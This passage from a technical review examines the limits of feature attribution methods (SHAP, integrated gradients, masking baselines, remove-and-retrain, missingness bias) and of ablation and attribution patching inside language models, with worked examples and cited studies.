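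To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues take the two local behaviours and extend each with a straight line outside the neighbourhood. Changing a line's slope changes the average prediction, so they can choose slopes that give both models the same score. Any test based on the score then gives each answer with the same probability for both models. If it returns the first behaviour with probability 0.8, it is right 80% of the time for one model and 20% for the other.

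The theorem is about what users can infer from the scores of SHAP and integrated gradients, which both satisfy completeness and the linearity condition. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof of a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

It is also a worst-case result, so a test that fails for some models could still work for most of the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore calculated how often the sign of the score is wrong for models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, the sign of the score differed from the sign of the slope for at least 28.6% of models. For example, with $a = 1$, $n = 2$ and a baseline where $X$ averages 0 and $X^2$ averages 0.6, the slope is 1 but the score is −0.6. Their calculation requires the baseline to have mean zero, but their statement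 of the result omits this condition.

### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's outputs. The two tasks were to tell whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

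SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including gradients and a form of LIME, did much better on some tabular tasks. On the image datasets, where each pixel counted as a feature, all methods were close to random.

These results provide little evidence about LIME's default tabular software. Bilodeau and colleagues fitted their surrogate to the unbinned feature values of slightly perturbed inputs, so its coefficients resembled local slopes.

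The test for the first task also put SHAP at a disadvantage, because a high score counted as evidence that the output rises with the feature. Even in a linear model with a positive weight, SHAP gives the feature a negative score when its value is below average. On symmetric data, this test would do no better than chance for linear models, although dividing each score by the feature's deviation from its mean would recover the weights exactly. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a common way of reading SHAP scores than evidence that the scores contain no useful information.

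Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of survival. A theorem about features with many possible values doesn't strictly cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion could help alongside some criteria and harm alongside others, and these effects could average out to zero.

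Gradients are not a general solution either. Bilodeau and colleagues say that gradients reliably detect sensitivity within a small enough neighbourhood, but that its size depends on the model. The spam filter's score is flat at 1.01 links but starts to fall just below 1. A guarantee for every model in a class would require a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

### Querying the model directly

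For a precise question about a model's behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the relevant inputs. To find out whether the output depends on a feature within a distance $\delta$, a user can try $n$ random values in that range and check whether the output changes. If the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input, this test never reports a dependence that isn't there. It detects a change of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

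$$1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations are enough to detect such a change 92% of the time. The theorem still applies to complete and linear methods under the same limit on $L$.

The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels in a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate of over 90% requires about 20,000 evaluations. Users also rarely know $L$ for a large network, and without it, any number of random queries could miss a narrow spike in the output.

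Direct queries can also extrapolate, for example if a user changes only one of the lender's two income columns.

### Later impossibility results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features cannot represent even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups can. The paper criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, but it overlooks their proposal to query the model. Group scores could describe exclusive-or by treating its two inputs as one unit, but they would not show the user what each input does.

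Switching to another method based on the same axioms may not help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods tend to give similar attributions if they satisfy completeness and linearity and give unused features a score of zero. Methods can still disagree widely in practice if they violate one of these axioms or use different baselines. According to Sarpong and Commey, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

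*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear and equally good models rank them differently. A complete ranking normally means one that orders every pair of features, not one whose scores add up.

The lender's models $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on every applicant. A faithful ranking puts a different income column first for each model, whereas a stable ranking must be the same for both. Averaging the two models gives the columns equal weight, so the ranking is stable but the columns are tied.

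## Baselines, masks and integration paths in image and text models

Images have far more features than most tables, and those features depend on one another more strongly. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers, and most pixels have nearly the same colour as their neighbours. Estimating how some pixels vary given the others is therefore much harder than for ten columns of loan data. Most methods for images and text avoid this problem by replacing missing features with a simple stand-in, such as black pixels.

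### Stand-ins for missing pixels and words

The usual replacements for a masked part of an image are black, the dataset's mean colour, a random colour, noise and a blurred copy of that part. A black or grey square has straight edges and a flat interior, which few photographs contain. Blurring softens the edges but keeps some of the original information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, could still roughly tell what photographs showed after blurring them completely.

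For text, a method can delete a word, replace it with a special mask token, or set its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) to zero. No word has an embedding of zeros. Deleting "not" from "the food was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "food" leaves "the was not good", which hardly anyone would write. The language model BERT learned to predict words hidden behind mask tokens, but users who later train it to classify reviews usually train it only on complete ones.

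### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which avoids the problem of saturation by averaging the model's slope over a whole path instead of using the slope at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The score of feature $i$ is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

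where $\alpha$ rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the slopes at, typically, 20 to 300 points. The exact scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so a user can check whether there were enough points.

For a two-pixel image with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2)$ gives a high output when the left pixel is bright and the right one is dark. The output is 1 for the image (1, 0), where the left pixel is white and the right one is black.

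| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score for the white pixel | Score for the black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

On the path from the black baseline, the left pixel rises from 0 to 1 while its slope, $1 - x_2$, stays at 1, so its score is 1. The right pixel is 0 at both ends, so the factor $x_2 - x_2'$ makes its score 0, although the output would fall to 0 if that pixel were white. The white baseline swaps the two scores. From the grey baseline, each pixel moves by 0.5 and its slope has an average magnitude of 0.75, so each pixel scores 0.375.

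A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero in any network, and a baseline of another colour does the same to pixels of that colour. This matters when the evidence is dark. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, where some signs of the disease, such as bleeding, appear as dark spots.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. An output near zero is not enough, because tiny changes to a picture of a microscope could make the network give it a score of zero for "elephant", and the attributions could then reflect those changes. The paper considers a black image suitable. For text it uses zero embeddings, which it acknowledges are not a valid input, and argues that training tends to give unimportant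 words small embeddings. This may justify replacing one word's embedding with zero, but it does not establish how a network behaves when every word's embedding is zero.

Another option is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the data, a method Sarpong and Commey credit to Gabriel Erion and colleagues. Averaging over the black and white baselines in the example would give each pixel 0.5. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead samples baselines along the path, and presents this as a solution to the problem of choosing a baseline. But every point on a path from a black image to a photograph is black wherever the photograph is black, so those pixels still score zero.

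Axioms do not settle the choice of baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four new sets of axioms that do single out the method. Like the uniqueness theorem for Shapley values, these results assume that a way of representing absent features has already been chosen.

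Baseline Shapley also uses a single baseline but can give different scores from integrated gradients. For the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of (1, 0), because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because neither feature raises the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but they object that Shapley values require mixtures of the input and the baseline that may be very different from the training data.

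### Paths that leave the data

The straight path has a similar problem. From a black baseline, it runs through copies of the photograph that start almost black and gradually brighten. Sarpong and Commey point out that the first stretch of such a path can lie outside the data, where training does not constrain the model's gradients. In a text model, the intermediate points are scaled-down embeddings that generally match no word.

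*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a simple model of a chaotic fluid and on geoscience data, warns that a straight integration path between two physically possible states may cross regions with no physical meaning. It also notes that having to choose a baseline has the advantage of making explicit what the input is compared with.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes only some of the pixels at each step, starting with those that least affect the model's output, to reduce noise from regions where the slopes are erratic. Partway along, the image has finished pixels next to untouched black ones, which can be as unnatural as a dimmed photograph. The path can be up to $\sqrt{N}$ times as long as the straight line for $N$ features, or 388 times for the photograph of 150,528 values. Each step depends on the last, so the steps for one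 image cannot run in parallel.

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a variational autoencoder, a type of generative network, to learn the curved surface on which realistic images lie. The path follows the shortest route along this surface, which is meant to keep the images along it realistic. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses the slopes of the model being explained to find a path that avoids steep regions. This does not require a generative network, but it is not designed to keep the path among realistic images.

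Even a path that never leaves the data can give scores that depend on behaviour outside it. In the earlier example where two features are the cosine and sine of a random angle, all the data lie on a circle. Take (1, 0) as the baseline and (0, 1) as the input, and compare two models that agree everywhere on the circle:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + 5(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1).$$

Along the straight line, which cuts across the inside of the circle, the scores are (0, 1) for $f$ and (−5, 6) for $g$. A path along the circle gives the same scores. Every point on that path is realistic, but the method still uses the slope for one feature with the other held fixed, and changing only one feature moves the input off the circle. Keeping the path on the data solves this problem only if the data have some width in every direction, which is doubtful for images.

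The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies when the integration path changes. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution along any path is the change in its function between the baseline and the input. Completeness and the theorem's linearity condition therefore hold for curved paths too.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses an integration path that restores the broad shapes of an image before the fine detail. It compares this path with two others on 500 photographs, using the DiffID score. The score is high if restoring the top-ranked pixels first brings the prediction back quickly and deleting them first destroys it quickly.

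| Method | All-zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral path is the least sensitive to the baseline. But its large advantage over the straight path almost disappears when both start from a blurred image. The guided path also does slightly better from the mean colour. For ordinary integrated gradients, changing the baseline from zero to blur nearly doubled the score. The scores also come from deleting and restoring pixels, so they depend on how the network reacts to incomplete images.

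### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker who worked with Mentch.) They took photographs from ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. Their network, a ResNet-50, classified 76.68% of the original test images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images, not from the loss of information.

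Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), applies the idea of permute-and-relearn to images. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour, then trains and tests a new network on the modified images. If the method ranked the pixels well, the new network should be inaccurate. They trained five networks for each setting to average out random variation.

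| How the method chose 90% of the pixels to remove | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector that ignores the network | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% |

By this measure, integrated gradients was worse than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both calculate the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

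The simpler methods did poorly partly because ROAR removed the pixels with the highest scores first, which treated pixels with large negative scores as unimportant. Squaring the scores before sorting made these methods slightly better than random.

The compensation effect also influences the results. A new network can infer isolated missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), revised for a workshop in 2026, finds that ROAR and a related benchmark persistently favour blurry attributions. A method could therefore do better just by spreading its scores over neighbouring pixels.

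*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also objects that the positions of the missing pixels can be a clue. If a method marked giraffes perfectly, it would leave giraffe-shaped holes, and the new network could learn to recognise them. The accurate method would then get a bad score.

As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained networks are not the network that produced the attributions, so ROAR has the same limitation as LOCO and permute-and-relearn.

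### Missingness bias in image classifiers

Jain and colleagues called the distortion caused by stand-ins "missingness bias" and asked whether it depends on the kind of network. They compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The ResNet, a convolutional network, slides small filters across the image, so it needs a value for every pixel. A vision transformer cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that records the patch's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a method can remove a patch by dropping its token.

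When half the patches were blacked out, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, evidently because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. Even with a quarter of the image black, its new predictions had little to do with the original content. The transformer mostly kept its prediction or switched to a related class when the same patches were dropped. Filling the ResNet's patches with the mean colour or random colours gave much the same result as black. Blurring them reduced the bias but did not remove it.

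The bias also made explanations unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. For the ResNet, explanations made with different colours agreed little more than random ones. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly because dropping a token involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were accurate.

A more informative test removed the highest-scoring patches and recorded how quickly the prediction changed. The ResNet's own LIME explanation did no better than a random one, but the transformer's own explanation did best, ahead of one made for an otherwise identical transformer with different starting weights.

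The transformer was also not trained on images with dropped tokens, so Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches removed. Retraining greatly changed the ResNet's behaviour and made its LIME explanations better than random, but hardly changed the transformer's behaviour. Dropped tokens explain only part of the difference between the two networks, because the transformer was also much less biased than the ResNet when both received black squares.

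Discarding tokens may not prevent missingness bias in transformers, although some researchers treated the problem as solved by 2025. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that a method can discard tokens without causing this bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on brain scans and blacked out patches that did not contain the tumour. In their example, the prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. When they hid the tokens instead, they often found more bias than with their own correction.

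Their correction leaves the network unchanged and replaces its raw class scores $z$ for a masked input with $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected scores predict the class the network gave to the complete input. They measured bias as the difference between how often the network predicts each class for masked and for complete inputs. The correction often reduced this bias at least as much as retraining the network did, although retraining did best on the brain scans.

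Like surrogate regression for conditional Shapley values, this correction learns from incomplete inputs, but it uses only the distorted class scores, not the remaining features. If masking has made two different images produce the same scores, their corrected scores will also be the same. The correction can therefore restore the right share of "tumor" predictions without restoring the network's use of the visible tumour. In tests on brain scans with the correction, LIME and SHAP identified patches that better preserved the model's confidence, so the correction improved more than the class shares.

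Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can overfit when there are many classes. It has six parameters for two classes, but would need ten billion for a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens.

### Training text models with masks

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when explanations rely on inputs unfamiliar to the model, they depend on its random starting weights and training settings. Suppose someone trains BERT to rate the sentiment of single words and then explains each rating by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation uses the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. That output depends largely on the starting weights and settings, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data.

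To compare stand-ins, they trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two text classification tasks, with ten training runs for each combination. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random in five ways. Inserting mask tokens and changing the attention mask, a setting that stops the rest of the network from using a token, worked best. Zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did, and deleting tokens lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than changing the attention mask did.

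Their remedy is to add a copy of each example to the training data, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This improved accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the stand-ins they tested. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Unlike in ROAR, the retrained model can be deployed, so the explanations describe the model in use. An auditor who receives a finished model can't use this remedy.

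Explanations for the retrained models often looked worse on standard tests. One test, comprehensiveness, measures how far the model's confidence falls without the words the explanation ranked highest. For a simple random search over sets of words, this score was up to 24 points lower after retraining. According to Hase and colleagues, the scores differ because unfamiliar inputs easily push an ordinary model's confidence towards 0 or 1. A high score on an ordinary model can therefore partly reflect extrapolation.

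### Filling gaps with a generative model

Generative infilling is conditional replacement for images. A generative network fills the missing area with plausible content based on the surrounding pixels, and the method averages the classifier's output over many such infills. Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues applied this to image classifiers in 2018, as did Chirag Agarwal and Anh Nguyen in 2019. Good infills leave no black squares in the image, but Sridhar and colleagues object that such methods are complex and can introduce their own artifacts.

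The attribution also depends on the infilling network's assumptions. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if it detects a boat and 0 otherwise, and its average output over all photographs is 0.1. When the boat is removed from a photograph of a harbour to explain the classifier's output, one infilling network fills the gap with another boat 70% of the time, while a second always fills it with open water.

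| Infilling network | $v$(harbour without the boat) | Shapley value of the boat | Shapley value of the harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paints a boat 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Always paints water | 0 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The classifier and the photograph are the same in both rows. If 70% of such harbours really contain boats, the first row gives the correct conditional values, including credit for the harbour, which the classifier ignores. But a user who doesn't know the true percentage can't tell whether the harbour's score reflects how often real harbours contain boats or only how often they do in the infilling network's training data.

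Hase and colleagues' experiment suggests that such errors can be large. The fifth way of removing words filled the gaps using a language model such as BERT and averaged the classifier's predictions over the results. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best stand-in. If both the infilling model and the classifier had given the true probabilities, this average would have been the best possible prediction from the remaining words. At least one of them must therefore have been far from correct, and filling in 80% of a sentence is hard for any infilling model.

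A generative network can also supply the baseline for integrated gradients. *GANMEX* (2020) uses one to create a realistic image of a different class. On a variant of ROAR, these baselines did better than a zero baseline and an average over baselines from the data. However, the resulting attributions explain only why the network chose one class over another.

### Token attribution in large language models

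Researchers who attribute a large language model's answer to its prompt tokens still have no standard way to remove a token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides tokens with the attention mask, which keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, and *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace. None of these is clearly neutral. For example, an end-of-sequence token normally marks the end of a text, so a long run of them in the middle of a prompt is very different from ordinary training text.

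The choice affects which attribution method seems best. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that test results depend on how tokens are deleted, and that comparisons should use identical deletions. Identical deletions make a comparison fair, but its result may not hold for other deletions. For example, the attribution graphs improved on five existing methods in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, but every comparison used end-of-sequence tokens.

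To test a model that takes both images and text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs parts of the image and replaces words of the question with padding tokens. Blurring leaves some information behind, while padding removes the word completely. In a joint test, padding out a word could therefore change the answer more than blurring an image patch, even if the model relied on both equally.

Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and remove the rest. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this favours methods with high average scores. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps three times as many tokens as one whose scores average 0.2, so the model may give the same answer only because it has more of the prompt. The paper proposes rescaling the scores so that every method keeps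 the same expected amount of the prompt.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effect of masking tokens and the model was trained on masked contexts. Gradient methods fail the first condition because they describe only tiny changes, and methods that mask tokens in an ordinary model fail the second. Developers can meet the second condition when they train a model, as Hase and colleagues did with BERT, but someone who can only send prompts to a finished model cannot, and often cannot change its attention mask either.

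## Ablation and linear approximation inside language models

Researchers also use attribution to find which internal parts of a language model produce a behaviour. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called the residual stream at that position, and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads add information copied from other positions, and neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. The output of a head or neuron on a given prompt is its activation. To score a component, a researcher replaces its activation and records how the model's output changes.

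All the activations in a network come from one prompt, and earlier ones determine later ones, so they depend strongly on one another. Replacing one can easily create a combination that no prompt would produce.

### What to put in place of an activation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares ways of ablating the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For each component, the paper measures the loss gap, or how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's.

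| Ablation | Replacement for the activation | Loss gap relative to optimal ablation (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Resampling | Its value on another random prompt | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Mean | Its average over the task's prompts | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | Its value on the same sentence with other names | 1.1 times | 1 |
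| Optimal | The constant that gives the smallest loss gap | 1 | 0.907 |

Resampling ablation applies marginal replacement to an activation, and mean ablation applies the shortcut from line 12 of SHAP's derivation. Counterfactual ablation preserves more of the dependence between components because the original and counterfactual sentences share most of their words. However, it requires suitable sentence pairs for every task, which are hard to design for more general behaviours.

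A small example shows why the gaps differ. Suppose a component's activation is 1 on half of all prompts and 3 on the other half, and the rest of the model squares it, so the output is 1 or 9. Replacing the activation with zero gives an average squared error of 41, resampling it gives 32, and replacing it with its mean gives 17. The best constant is about 2.24, which makes the output 5 and the error 16.

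All four replacements remove any information the activation carried about the prompt, which Li and Janson call deletion. They attribute any error above the optimum to spoofing, in which the replacement inserts false information. The replacement can make the model treat the prompt like a different one, or it can conflict with the remaining activations in a way that never happened in training, which is extrapolation.

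Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a smaller gap than the optimal constant. The gap for a random replacement is the average of the gaps for the possible constants, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them. But the optimal constant may be an activation the component never has, such as 2.24 in the example.

The choice of ablation method also affects the search for circuits, which are small sets of connections that reproduce a behaviour when everything else is ablated. With circuits of 1,000 connections for the sentences about names, optimal ablation gave a loss gap 32% smaller than counterfactual ablation did, 62% smaller than mean ablation and 88% smaller than resampling. Under the other ablation methods, an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and a gap 84% to 85% smaller than a circuit that other researchers had mapped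 by hand for this task. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better than the manual one.

Li and Janson conclude that spoofing had made the manual circuit look worse than it was. Another possibility is that the constants do part of the task and the circuit gets credit for it. The constants contain no information about the individual prompt, but Li and Janson fit them to prompts of one type, so they could still convey that the next word should be a name.

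*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits each component's constant separately, starting from the mean and training for up to 1,000 steps. These constants may no longer be optimal when a circuit search ablates many components at once. Li and Janson instead fit the constants and the circuit together.

They also used optimal ablation to look for the layers that recall facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The usual method adds random noise to the words "Eiffel Tower", then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. When an optimal constant replaced the noise, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. This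 pattern is clearer, but it doesn't prove that optimal ablation is more accurate, because nobody knows the correct location.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Even an activation copied from a real prompt can be unrealistic in combination with the activations around it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They show that this can happen for almost any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where the range of each coordinate doesn't depend on the others.

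In tests on language models, three common interventions all moved activations away from their natural distribution. One of them replaced the activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features.

This doesn't undermine a claim about the output if the change has no effect on later layers. But it can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They built a small network with three hidden units, whose sum is positive for class A and zero for class B. Each class has two natural activations. To test whether the difference between the classes' mean activations encodes the class, they added this difference to each B activation.

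| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A1 and A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both altered activations are classified as A, which appears to confirm the hypothesis, but B1 reaches class A through unit 3, which no natural activation uses. B2 reaches class A through unit 1, as A1 does, although Grant and colleagues say that the intervention works only by activating the hidden pathway through unit 3.

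They also report that the effect disappears when they move the altered activations to the nearest point between A1 and A2, and they take this to confirm that unnatural activations caused it. In both cases, however, that point is the average of A1 and A2. Although the network assigns both A1 and A2 to class A, it doesn't assign their average to that class either. An average of natural activations can itself be off-distribution, which is also a weakness of mean ablation.

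Hidden pathways can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network still assigns the altered B1 to class A when an additional context input is zero. When that input is 0.8, the network assigns the altered B1 to a third class, which no natural activation would get at that input value. Testing a real language model in every context is impossible.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues train interventions with an added penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a simulation, training with this penalty alone reduced the distance between the natural and altered distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues warn that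 smaller distances don't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with its activation on a reference prompt. For example, the original prompt might ask for the country of Barcelona and the reference prompt for the country of Beijing. If $n(x)$ is the component's activation on the original prompt $x$, $n(x')$ its activation on the reference prompt, and $L$ a measure of the output, the component's effect is

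$$I(n) = L\bigl(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\bigr) - L(x).$$

This requires a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching therefore estimates the effect by treating the rest of the model as linear:

$$\hat I(n) = \bigl(n(x') - n(x)\bigr)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n(x)}.$$

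It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components at once. The method resembles gradient times input, with the reference prompt as the baseline.

The estimate can miss important components when attention saturates. An attention head scores each position by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that position. The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher on the original prompt, which gives it a weight of 0.998. With the key from the reference prompt, the scores are equal and the weight falls to 0.5.

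| Method | Estimated change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | −0.498 |
| Attribution patching, gradient on the original prompt | −0.015 |
| Same formula, gradient at the reference key | −1.5 |
| Average gradient at ten points between the two scores | −0.498 |

The softmax is nearly flat at the original prompt, so attribution patching misses 97% of the change. At the reference key the softmax is steep, and the estimate exceeds the largest possible change in an attention weight. The direction of patching therefore matters for gradient methods. For instance, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) patches original activations into the altered prompt, so it takes its gradients on that prompt.

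The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over several points, each of which adds computation. With enough points, it gives exactly the effect of activation patching for a single component, including the effect of any unnatural combination that the patch creates.

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, corrects the saturation error by recomputing the softmax with the new query or key and approximating only the rest of the model. This would give the exact change of −0.498 in the example. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

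AtP\* also addresses effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the linear approximation overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the total estimate is 0.01. GradDrop, the correction, repeats the estimate once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a six-layer model, blocking the later layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other four gives 0.01. The average, after the method's rescaling, is 0.21.

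That is twice the true effect, but overestimates are easy to correct. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which components to test first with activation patching. To check for components they missed, they patch random subsets of the untested components and calculate an upper bound on the largest remaining effect.

They tested the method on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching needed less computation to find the most important components than any alternative they tried, and recomputing the softmax removed many of its false negatives. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that the basic method had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, such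 as two indirect effects that cancelled.

GradDrop is less useful when the estimates cover many prompts, because the cancellations vary from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the basic method for neurons tested on many prompts.

Even exact activation patching can underestimate a component's importance, because later components may change their behaviour to make up for its loss. This is like the compensation effect in LOCO, except that it happens without retraining the model.

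### Relevance patching

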